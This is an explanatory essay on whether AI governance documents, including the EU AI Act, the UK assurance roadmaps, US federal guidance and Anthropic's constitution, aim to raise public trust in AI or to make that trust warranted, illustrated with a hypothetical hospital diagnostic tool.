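# Public trust and warranted trust as aims of AI governance documents

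## Trust, trustworthiness and two aims for AI policy

"Trustworthy AI" has become a common goal of laws, standards and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI), but there is no agreement on what the phrase means. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that came out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the disagreement to four worldviews. Part of the disagreement has a simpler explanation, which is that officials or executives who set out to build trust may have different aims. They may want more people to trust AI, or they may want people to trust it where it deserves trust and not elsewhere. The same measures often serve both aims, but in some circumstances the two aims require opposite measures.

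These aims appear in several kinds of document. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, defined AI governance broadly as every means by which governments, or the people who design, buy or use AI, can influence how the technology develops and what it does. By that definition, a governance document may be a statute, official guidance on how to apply one, a technical standard, a company's own framework for managing risk, or the rules a developer publishes for how its model should behave. All of these set out how an AI system or the organisation responsible for it should act, though only some are legally binding.

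### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that checks chest scans for signs of a tumour, and a radiologist makes the final decision. The two disagree on 100 of every thousand scans. Each scan either shows signs of a tumour or doesn't, so one of them is right each time. If the tool is right on 80 of those 100 scans, a radiologist who always keeps to her own reading gets 20 right, and one who always defers to the tool gets 80 right. If the tool is right on only 20, perhaps because its developers built it with scans from a different make of machine, a radiologist who always defers gets 60 fewer scans right than one who keeps to her own reading.

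Suppose the radiologist cannot tell the tool's good advice from its bad. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the tool is right, and *f* the share in which she follows it. The share of disagreements in which she makes the correct call is then *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Increasing *f* changes this share by 2*p* − 1 times the increase, which is a gain if the tool is right more than half the time and a loss if it is right less than half the time. Whether more trust in the tool is good for patients therefore depends on *p*, which a survey of radiologists' confidence cannot measure.

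### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude in which the radiologist relies on the tool and accepts the risk that it will fail. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, which has it if it deserves that trust for a stated task in a stated setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction and treats trust as a relation that generally has three parts, since one person trusts another *to do* something. Policy discussions can easily overlook the third part, the task. A tool may deserve trust on adults' scans but not on children's, and its average performance across both groups would not accurately describe its performance on either.

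Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output, whatever one feels about the tool. A radiologist whose hospital obliges her to follow the tool relies on it even if she doesn't trust it, while a colleague may think highly of a tool that he never opens. Most philosophers use the words a little differently, treating trust as reliance with some further ingredient. Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Strictly speaking, *f* in the sum above measures reliance, so trust affects the patients only by changing *f*.

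Trust is calibrated when its level matches how trustworthy the system is, for whatever reason. It is warranted when it matches *because* it responds to the system's trustworthiness, so that it would fall if the system became less trustworthy.

Trust can be at the right level without being warranted, and this is easy to miss while a tool's performance stays the same. Two radiologists might both trust a good tool to the right degree, one after a year of comparing its findings with biopsy results and the other because the interface is handsome. If the vendor then ships an update that makes the tool less accurate but leaves the screen unchanged, the first radiologist's trust will fall as the errors mount up, while the second's will stay the same and become misplaced. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, give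 a milder example of a shopper who trusts an online store because its website looks polished. The shopper may well be right about the goods, but has no real evidence of their quality. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a causal definition, on which trust is warranted only if a change in the model's trustworthiness could change that trust.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found that the most common terms were "calibrated trust" (16 papers), "appropriate reliance" (eight) and "warranted trust" (six). Earlier authors had often treated such terms as interchangeable. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), for instance, equates warranted trust with trust that matches trustworthiness, a definition that does not distinguish between the two radiologists.

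It also matters whom or what the radiologist trusts. She can judge the current version of the tool from her year of biopsy results, but whether the next version will be as good depends on the vendor. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, objects that recent policy treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system and not of the corporation behind it. Technical trustworthiness is easier to standardise and audit, but in Angel's view this framing plays down companies' power and the vulnerability of the people who depend on them. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, likewise insist that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are not interchangeable. A document that promises "trust in AI" without saying whom or what is to be trusted could mean any of these.

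### Four combinations

There are four possible combinations of whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. CDEI's roadmap set these out and argued for a market in AI assurance, meaning services that test, audit or certify systems and report the results to those who must decide whether to trust them.

| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
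| **People trust it** | Justified trust: they get the benefits of a good system | Misplaced trust: they run risks they have not recognised |
| **People do not trust it** | (Unjustified) mistrust: they forgo a good system | No name in the roadmap: they avoid the harm |

According to CDEI, misplaced trust exposes people to potential harm, and mistrust of a good system means missing its benefits. It does not name the remaining case, in which people distrust something that does not deserve trust. The omission is understandable in a document about encouraging a market, but such distrust is as much a success as justified trust. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, argue that conditional distrust may itself be a value, because it can prevent misbehaviour when people voice it through suitable channels. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial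 intelligence systems* makes a similar case for vigilance backed by proper oversight. *Between map and maze*, a review of work on trust in healthcare AI, however, found that only 17 of 82 papers mentioned distrust, and that some of those linked it to human factors that people may not be able to influence.

Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, which the table does not show, and a single system can sit in different cells for different tasks. More important, the cell for justified trust includes both radiologists described above, the one with the biopsy results and the one who likes the screen, because it requires only that people trust the system and that the system deserves it. CDEI does say elsewhere in the roadmap that people need evidence to justify their trust, which is closer to warranted trust, but the table does not show this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy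 separates the two ideas by calling trust "justified" when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and "well-grounded" when its object is trustworthy. If a vendor deceives a careful buyer with a convincing but false test report, the buyer's trust is justified but not well-grounded.

### Where the two aims agree and where they part

A document has a trust-raising aim if its authors count more trust as success. It has a warranted-trust aim if they count a better match between trust and trustworthiness as success, even when trust falls. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports an earlier call to distinguish more clearly between promoting trust in AI and justifying it. Mehrotra and colleagues observe that interest in calibrating trust in automation grew more slowly than interest in promoting that trust.

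Suppose the hospital's tool is good but the radiologists distrust it. Both aims then require trust to rise. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a similar medical example, of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles, because they mistakenly believed the vaccine was more dangerous. The two aims agree that trust should rise, but not on how to raise it. If the aim is only to raise trust, a better-looking screen will serve as well as a published trial. A good tool may also fail to get the right response. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands.

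When the tool is bad and the radiologists trust it, the two aims conflict. An official who wants trust to be warranted would publish the error rate and welcome the drop in confidence, while one who wants to raise trust would have to count the publication as a setback. ECPR's *Worthy of Trust?* (2025), the outline of a conference panel by the political scientists Martino Maggetti and Madalina Busuioc, warns that trying to maximise citizens' trust in AI regardless of how well systems perform may produce "manufactured trust". Flanders and Nungsari cite a later work in which the same two scholars argue against making maximum trust an unqualified goal of governance.

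Most buyers, however, do not know how good their tool is. Someone who aims to raise trust will try to persuade the radiologists to follow it, while someone who aims for warranted trust will look for evidence of how good it is. If the hospital thinks its tool is equally likely to be right in 80 of the 100 disagreements or in 20, the radiologists can expect 50 correct calls however often they follow it, so persuading them to follow it more does not change the expected number. A trial that shows which tool the hospital has bought raises that number to 80, because the radiologists can then follow the good tool or ignore the bad one.

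The case for persuasion is stronger if most tools are good. Suppose four in five of the tools on the market are of the better sort. A hospital that follows whatever tool it buys can then expect 68 correct calls out of 100, against 32 if it ignores the tool, so a campaign for more trust would do real good. Testing first still gives 80, but trials take money and time, and a defender of the trust-raising aim could reasonably reply that the extra 12 correct calls are not always worth the delay. That reply depends on knowing that most tools are good, which itself requires evidence.

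Vendors' assurances about their own conduct are weak evidence of trustworthiness. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company's internal governance is necessary but cannot by itself be a reliable signal to those who decide which systems to adopt, because the company can cut it back when priorities shift and outsiders will see little of the change. CDEI distinguishes the information problem of finding out whether a system is trustworthy from the communication problem of conveying that finding to people with less expertise. A persuasive campaign does not solve the communication problem if nobody has established whether the system is trustworthy, because there is no finding to convey.

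### O'Neill's argument against "more trust"

The best-known case against the aim of raising trust is O'Neill's (2013) ten-minute talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, which is not about AI. She thinks three common claims about public life are misconceived, namely that trust has declined, that there should be more of it, and that the task is to rebuild it. She said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. In her view, the proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. For example, a schoolteacher may deserve trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

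This rests on a premise that O'Neill had stated more exactly in the lecture on audit. Trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people who dupe others. If that is right, the amount of trust in a society has no fixed value for those who place it. It follows, as she says there, that audits which encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

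O'Neill's complaint about opinion polls follows from the same premise. Her lecture cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI survey in which 90% of respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a type of person, which people can hold without the evidence needed to judge whether a particular doctor deserves trust. O'Neill compares the inference from trust to trustworthiness with the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. In 2009 she took the polls to show declining trust in the professions and institutions under the strictest supervision, but in 2013 she found little evidence of decline. Her argument about the aim does not depend on the level of trust, so it holds on either reading.

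The premise may have exceptions, since trust can do some good even when it does not rest on a correct judgement of the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "therapeutic" trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, in the hope that the trust will make the teenager more responsible. It also mentions patients who trust emergency doctors because doing so keeps them calm. But the teenager benefits only if the trust has its intended effect, and staying calm does little for a patient whose doctor is incompetent. The exception is weaker still for a diagnostic tool, since confidence does not make the software more accurate. In his 2018 lecture *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter invoked O'Neill and applied the conclusion to algorithms, telling machine-learning researchers that organisations should not be aiming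 to "increase trust".

Finally, trust is something that other people give, so an organisation cannot produce or rebuild it and can only give them a basis for it. O'Neill asks that the organisation be trustworthy and provide evidence that ordinary people can use. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without questions. She trusts the shop because its owners have made themselves vulnerable to her. A vendor who agreed to compensate the hospital for every tumour that its tool missed would be offering the radiologists much the same kind of evidence.

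## What AI governance documents say they want from trust

Few governance documents state outright whether their authors want people to trust AI more or to trust it only where it deserves trust. Readers can usually infer this from whose trust the authors mean, whom or what they want people to trust, what they propose to measure, and whether they write about increasing, building, justifying or deserving trust. The clearest evidence is what they say should happen when a system turns out not to deserve trust, because the two aims then conflict.

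### Five questions for reading a document

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined most of these questions in roughly 100 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and research institutions. She pooled the documents from five earlier surveys, added some they had missed, and removed duplicates. Her collection leans towards texts in English, and she mostly reports what "few" or "most" guidelines contain, so her findings show how guidelines are typically worded better than they show exact proportions.

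Many of the documents aimed to win the general public's trust. Those from companies and business associations tended to refer to clients, customers and users, while those on healthcare also mentioned clinicians. Citizens and employees came up only occasionally. The choice of group matters because these groups face different risks. For example, the vendor of a hospital's diagnostic tool may win the trust of the purchasing department without giving any evidence to the patients who would suffer from a missed tumour.

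The guidelines also differ on whom or what people should trust. The Asilomar AI Principles concern trust among AI researchers and developers, while other guidelines concern trust in the system itself or in the people who design it. Reinhardt found that authors lumped together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. Readers need to know which kind a document means, because evidence for one may be of little use in judging another, as with the hospital's tool and its vendor.

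The verbs in AI governance documents are mostly about increasing trust. Reinhardt found authors who wanted to advance, build, create, cultivate, elevate, foster, increase, inspire, maintain or promote it. Some wrote of earning trust, which means getting it through conduct that deserves it. "Build" is ambiguous, because a vendor can build trust with a clinical trial or with an advertisement. Only a few guidelines contained warnings about blind or excessive trust, and a few more suggested that there might be an "appropriate" or "correct" level. Most authors valued trust as a means to something else, usually the economic and social benefits of AI. Someone who values trust because it leads people to use AI will tend to want more of it, unless they have another reason to want less.

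The measure a document proposes is often a better guide to its aim than the verb it uses. A hospital measures adoption if it counts how many radiologists use its AI tool, and trustworthiness if it compares the tool's findings with biopsy results. To learn whether the radiologists' trust is warranted, it would have to check whether they use the tool less when its accuracy falls. Reinhardt found no agreement on what makes AI trustworthy in the documents she reviewed. They linked the word to transparency, robustness, privacy, fairness, human oversight, economic growth and much else, and no single principle appeared in all of them. They also rarely addressed conflicts between these principles, such as between transparency and privacy. She concludes that "trustworthiness" risks becoming a label for everything people consider good, which would be too broad to turn into a working test.

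Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, found more agreement in a smaller and more official set of documents. They compared ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with research on trustworthy AI, searching 322,209 publications and reviewing 650 by hand. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Countries defined these terms differently, but they did not substantially disagree. The two results are compatible, since five governments with similar commitments are likely to agree more than a hundred varied organisations would. Neither result settles what governments want from trust. Toney-Wails and her co-authors sorted the policy texts under 19 themes, from accessibility to users, and trust was not one of them. They found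 agreement on the properties a system should have, but governments could still disagree about how much people should trust it.

Documents are weakest on what should happen when a system fails. Reinhardt found that authors rarely mentioned that trust can erode or be lost. She also noticed that most wrote as if the organisation seeking trust controlled the outcome, and paid little attention to the person deciding whether to give it. Toney-Wails and colleagues did find provisions for failure under the heading of accountability. Australia, Canada and Japan want people to be able to intervene when a system causes harm, Australia and the UK emphasise that those affected should be able to challenge a decision, and Australia mentions compensation. These provisions deal with the harm but leave open whether anyone should tell the system's other users to trust it less.

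### The European Union's guidelines, White Paper and AI Act

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission to advise it, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023), the group called trust the "bedrock of societies" and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It set seven requirements for AI systems: human control, safety and resilience to faults, privacy and proper data management, openness to inspection, fair treatment of people whatever their background, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for what the system does.

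The guidelines are mainly about deserving trust, because they describe what a system should be like and give developers a list of questions for checking it. They also say that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles.

The Commission's 2020 White Paper gave more weight to adoption. It called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the uptake of AI, and lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake". It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", a set of rules that would give citizens the confidence to use AI applications. The Commission also considered it essential that public services, especially healthcare and transport, rapidly begin using AI products.

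The White Paper argues that rules will make AI trustworthy and that people will then trust it enough to use it. The second part is an empirical claim about behaviour, and it shows that the White Paper aims for more than warranted trust. If the rules worked but many citizens still held back from using AI because they could not tell good systems from bad, their caution might be reasonable, but the Commission would have missed its goal. It could then make the evidence easier to judge, which would serve both public and warranted trust, or campaign for confidence, which might serve only public trust.

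The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to put this ecosystem into law, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Legislators therefore want more use only of AI that fits this description, and the spread of a popular but dangerous system would not count as success. Article 1 does not mention whether people can recognise such AI. Ho and Caals (2024) note in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* that "trustworthy" and related words appear more than 20 times in the Act. Article 3 defines some 70 terms, including "risk" and "deep fake", but not "trustworthy".

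### Whether the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the 2021 proposal implicitly defined a trustworthy system as one whose risks are acceptable, and that this is a poor definition. According to one of the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law), high-risk systems should undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before sale to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. One of those requirements was that any risk remaining after the developer's precautions be "acceptable", and the Commission proposed to ban practices whose risks it considered unacceptable. The expert group had also written of unacceptable harm in 2019, but the idea was absent from the White Paper.

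Laux and his co-authors object that the proposal left most judgements about whether a risk is acceptable to the developers, who want to sell the system. These are value judgements, and members of the public may see the same risks very differently from experts, but the proposal gave no defined role to the people about whom a system makes decisions. It also drew a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI before a system reached the market. Laux and his co-authors think that institutions have to establish and maintain trustworthiness over time, through controls, communication and accountability. A legal label of "trustworthy" therefore blurs the difference between how much people trust a system and how much they should. They add that trust may be open to gaming, since the promise of a human overseer may reassure people even if the overseer has little effect on the decision.

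Much of this criticism still applies to the final Act. The sentence about ensuring trustworthiness through a conformity assessment remains in *Recital 123*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act. Article 9 still requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Legislators also limited the scope of third-party assessment for high-risk systems other than those related to products, "at least in an initial phase". *Recital 125*, in the same copy, gives their reasons as the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks.

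The final Act also contains a broader idea of trustworthiness. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to the seven principles of 2019, describing them as non-binding and intended to help ensure that AI is trustworthy and ethically sound. Nobody has to apply this broader idea in full. The criticism is sound as an account of the Act's narrower idea of trustworthiness, which has legal force.

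Ho and Caals, who write mainly about digital health, reject the charge of conflation. On their reading, the Act tries to create an "epistemic environment of trust", in which people can reasonably trust systems they cannot check themselves. Nobody has time to investigate every product, so providers test and document their systems, authorities supervise the providers, and users look for the CE marking, by which a provider indicates that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. Ho and Caals call such requirements "proxies of trustworthiness", meaning visible actions by a provider that stand in for qualities a user cannot see. The proxies become more demanding as the risk increases, so acceptable risk is a tool for deciding how much evidence to require, not a definition of trustworthiness.

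Ho and Caals also point out that the Act requires risk management of a high-risk system to continue throughout its life, including after it goes on sale. The Act also provides regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider tests an innovative system under an authority's supervision according to an agreed plan. Ho and Caals think the standard proxies may be inadequate there, so providers and authorities have to negotiate new ones. These provisions address part of the complaint about a once-and-for-all label, although the 2021 proposal already included monitoring after sale, which did not satisfy Laux and his co-authors.

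A vendor's faulty update shows why the disagreement depends on how well tools are assessed and checked. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment if it affects compliance and the vendor did not plan for it in the original assessment. If the vendor carries out the new assessment honestly, or an authority catches it when it does not, the tool would lose its CE marking, and a radiologist who had relied on the marking would stop trusting the tool. Her trust in the marking would be warranted, even though she had never looked at an error rate. If the vendor assesses the change carelessly and nobody checks, the marking stays on a worse tool, and she is no better placed than a colleague who trusts it because the screen looks good. Ho and Caals describe how the arrangement should work, while Laux and colleagues identify the people whose honesty it depends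 on. Neither paper could include evidence from enforcement, because both appeared before the Act entered into force.

### What changed in 2026

That evidence will now take longer to arrive. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm considers the postponement of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems the most consequential change. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the amendments, explain that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing conformity were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The recitals also restate the aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, although the checks meant to support that aim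 do not yet apply to the systems whose obligations were postponed.

The amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which bears directly on people's ability to place trust well. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. Providers of AI and organisations that use it under their own authority ("deployers") previously had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

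Legislators said they made the change because those affected had told them that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms. They also gave the Commission and member states a duty to help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether a hospital had done its best to see that its radiologists knew enough about their tool. Now a hospital that has offered a reasonable course can satisfy an inspector even if the radiologists learned little from it. The new duty concerns effort, which weakens the nearest thing in the Act to a measure of whether users can judge a system.

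### Two British roadmaps

The UK's two roadmaps for AI assurance are closer in their aims than their different vocabulary suggests. CDEI organised the first, published in 2021, around "justified trust". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) does not use that phrase, and refers instead to increasing confidence, supporting adoption and driving growth.

CDEI also wanted people to use AI. It described consumer trust as crucial to widespread adoption, and warned that organisations that didn't trust AI would be less willing to adopt it. It also hoped that assurance would become an industry, like the UK's cyber security firms, which employed 43,000 people full-time in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. But it aimed mainly for warranted trust, because it said organisations should communicate their evidence so that people can "direct their trust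 or distrust accordingly". On this view, an assurance report would be successful if it led a hospital to reject a bad tool.

CDEI also recognised that a country could have too much trust and too little at the same time. Some people might rely on unsafe systems while organisations elsewhere hesitated to deploy good ones. A national target for average trust would be of little use, because the average could stay the same while both problems got worse.

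In its 2021 roadmap, CDEI also observed that many assurance services focused on the risks that mattered most to a client's reputation. It warned of "ethics washing", in which a company commissions assurance selectively to look good, without addressing what makes its systems trustworthy or untrustworthy. It proposed clear requirements across the whole range of risks, accountability for meeting them, and a market of independent assessors, because a company's checks on itself would often not be enough to justify trust.

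Economic goals have become more prominent in the 2025 roadmap. In her foreword, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, wrote that a world-leading assurance market could increase confidence in AI, drive growth and attract businesses that want to adopt it. The government put the market's value at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. But the roadmap's reasoning still starts with trustworthiness. Assurance provides ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". This can increase confidence, which supports adoption and growth.

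CDEI allowed for evidence that would lead people to distrust a system, but in 2025 the UK government described only evidence that raises confidence. It did not say what should happen if an assessor finds that a system does not deserve confidence. The government also wrote about confidence in the assurance market, which is separate from confidence in AI. Customers might come to think well of assessors whether or not the systems they examine are good.

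Even so, the 2025 roadmap does not aim only to raise confidence. It states that the quality of the assurance services on the market is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. The government considered a quality mark for assurance processes, which could have raised confidence quickly, but decided that the market was not ready, partly because a certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist. It chose slower measures: a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

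### The United States and other countries

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe a federal approach that since January 2025 has emphasised American leadership and removing barriers to AI development, while state laws supply many of the binding rules. One of the two federal documents most relevant to trust is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its title presents public trust as a means of speeding up the government's use of AI, which is a trust-raising aim. The body is stricter, requiring agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and to stop using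 any system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The other document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and which remains voluntary, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. NIST expects good risk management to make systems more trustworthy, and public trust to follow. Because trust is a by-product, an organisation can apply the whole framework without asking how much anyone trusts it. NIST also advises, but cannot require, organisations to safely halt development and deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks.

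All five countries whose policies Toney-Wails and her co-authors compared adhere to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD, much like the EU's expert group, uses "trustworthy" to describe the system. Since 2024 its principles have also called for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

Australia's documents treat trust more plainly as a means to adoption. Reinhardt quotes the country's ethics framework, which lists the benefits AI might bring to the economy, society and the environment and argues that citizens would need to trust AI applications for the country to obtain them. Australia's later policy for the government's own use of AI rests on a similar argument, that a lack of public trust holds back adoption. The policy also gives people some evidence for judging whether to trust that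 use, since it requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI and to name officials who are accountable for it.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 begin with the principle that trust is the foundation, on the grounds that innovation and adoption will stagnate without it. Another of their seven principles is that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint. The guidelines are unusually direct about which to favour when in doubt. If nobody yet knows whether a hospital's AI tool is good, the principle favours trying it. Someone who aims for warranted trust would want it tested first, which the word "responsible" also allows.

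### Companies' own documents

Some companies put conditions on trust, even though they have an interest in being trusted by their customers. Reinhardt quotes IBM's statement that "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". This makes explanation a condition of trust, which is stricter than asking for trust outright. But a bad system might still meet this condition, since an explanation can be convincing without being correct.

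Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to the idea of warranted trust. The constitution, which describes how the company wants the models to think and behave, says that people may reasonably depend on an AI model for information they cannot check, as they depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to whether it is reliable. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which human trust in AI responds to whether that trust is warranted. By this standard, a user's confidence in Claude should fall if Claude gets worse, even though Anthropic would lose business. The company also wants customers and users to be able to rely on its product, and the constitution does not say how to measure whether their trust responds in this way.

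### What happens when the aims conflict

The table applies the five questions to the documents whose authors give the fullest answers.

| Document | Whose trust | In whom or what | What the authors want to do | What they would measure | If a system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Society's | AI systems and those who develop and use them | Make AI deserve trust | Seven requirements | Do not go ahead with it in that form |
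| European Commission's White Paper (2020) | Citizens' | AI applications | Give people confidence | Uptake is the stated goal | Left to future rules |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Article 1 does not specify | AI systems | Promote the uptake of trustworthy AI | Conformity with legal requirements | Ban the worst practices; withdraw or recall systems |
| CDEI's roadmap (2021) | Buyers', users' and affected people's | Systems and the organisations behind them | Build justified trust | Trustworthiness, against agreed criteria | People direct distrust at it |
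| UK government's roadmap (2025) | Businesses' and the public's | AI systems and the assurance market | Increase confidence | Trustworthiness; growth of the market | No provision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | The public's | Federal agencies' use of AI | Speed up use with the help of trust | Compliance with minimum practices | The agency stops using it, unless it has a waiver |
| NIST's framework (2023) | The public's | AI systems | Let trust follow from managing risk | Risks and trustworthy characteristics | Halt until the risks are manageable |
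| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Users' and society's | Claude and other AI models | Make trust respond to whether it is warranted | No measure | Trust should fall |

Nearly all these documents call for both more use of AI and better AI, and the two aims don't conflict as long as systems are good. If an audit found that the hospital's tool, which the radiologists had come to trust, was wrong in most of its disagreements with them, European authorities could have it withdrawn or recalled. An American federal hospital would have to stop using it if it failed the minimum practices. CDEI would count the radiologists' loss of confidence as a success for assurance. The 2025 roadmap gives no instruction for such a case, and the White Paper's standard of uptake would register only that the hospital used one fewer AI application.

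The documents with legal force deal with the conflict mostly by removing the system. This protects patients and spares officials from deciding how much people ought to trust AI. It is sensible for a single tool that is clearly bad, but works less well for one that is good on adults' scans and poor on children's. Such a tool may be worth keeping if its users learn to trust it only on adults' scans. That would take the kind of understanding that Article 4 of the AI Act now requires organisations only to support.

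Officials who remove a system must also decide how much to tell the public. News of the failure may make people warier of other tools, including good ones, and so slow the adoption that the White Paper and the memorandum were meant to encourage. Laux and colleagues cite an example from O'Neill in another field, the UK's mandatory annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were an attempt to show trustworthiness through openness, but they seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. An official whose superiors judge her by uptake would have some reason to withdraw the hospital's tool quietly, but if they judged her by whether trust is well placed, she would publish the finding in enough detail for other hospitals to check their own tools for the same fault.

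## Do trustworthy systems get trusted, and trusted systems get used?

The European Commission's White Paper and the UK government's 2025 roadmap both assume that trustworthiness leads to trust, trust to use, and use to benefits. Researchers have only a little evidence on the first step. They have much more on the second, but it fits the theory less well than officials might hope.

### From trustworthiness to trust

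The first step depends on people noticing that a system is trustworthy. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make the hospital's diagnostic tool more accurate, but radiologists judge it by whatever cues they have, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy. Everett and colleagues think that building better systems is likely to raise trust, but not guaranteed to.

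Laux and colleagues looked for evidence on this step in the public sector. In April 2022 they searched two research databases, found 541 papers, and kept 33 empirical ones after screening. Only nine of these tried to explain citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI. By their count, none of the nine had participants from the EU, although one was a British study from 2016, when the UK was still a member. They warn that the results may not hold for other times, places or services.

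Some of the measures that guidelines recommend most often had weak effects in these studies. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to weigh advice about world events and about whether offenders would reoffend, and found that an algorithm's transparency made little difference to trust. In Japan, Aoki found that explaining why a government was introducing chatbots had small effects, though reasons that benefited citizens directly, such as quicker and more uniform answers, raised trust. People also trusted a chatbot less on parenting than on sorting waste. In a second study, on plans for nursing care, Aoki again found no strong effect from stating the purpose, but a promise of human involvement raised trust.

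Another of Kennedy's results comes closest to testing the first step directly. For predicting reoffending, people generally preferred algorithms that used more data and more variables. It is encouraging that they responded to what they took for signs of quality, but an algorithm with more variables is not necessarily better.

Openness about risks may even lower trust. Drew, who reported in 2016 on research with the public for a UK government ethics framework, warned that engagement may "potentially decrease trust if too many hypothetical risks are highlighted", but this was a caution, not a measured effect. A fall in trust would be welcome where the risks are real. But a long list of hypothetical failures could make radiologists distrust a good tool, which would serve neither public trust nor warranted trust.

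Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, found that researchers often assume that trustworthy systems will be trusted. They reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed transparency or explainability, which many authors assumed would "build trust". The available evidence did not make clear when it did so or for whom, and few authors asked whether the explanations were accurate. Transparency may also reduce the need for trust, since people who can see what a system is doing take less of a risk in using it. Laux and colleagues add that it would be a fallacy to conclude from such results that secrecy produces trust.

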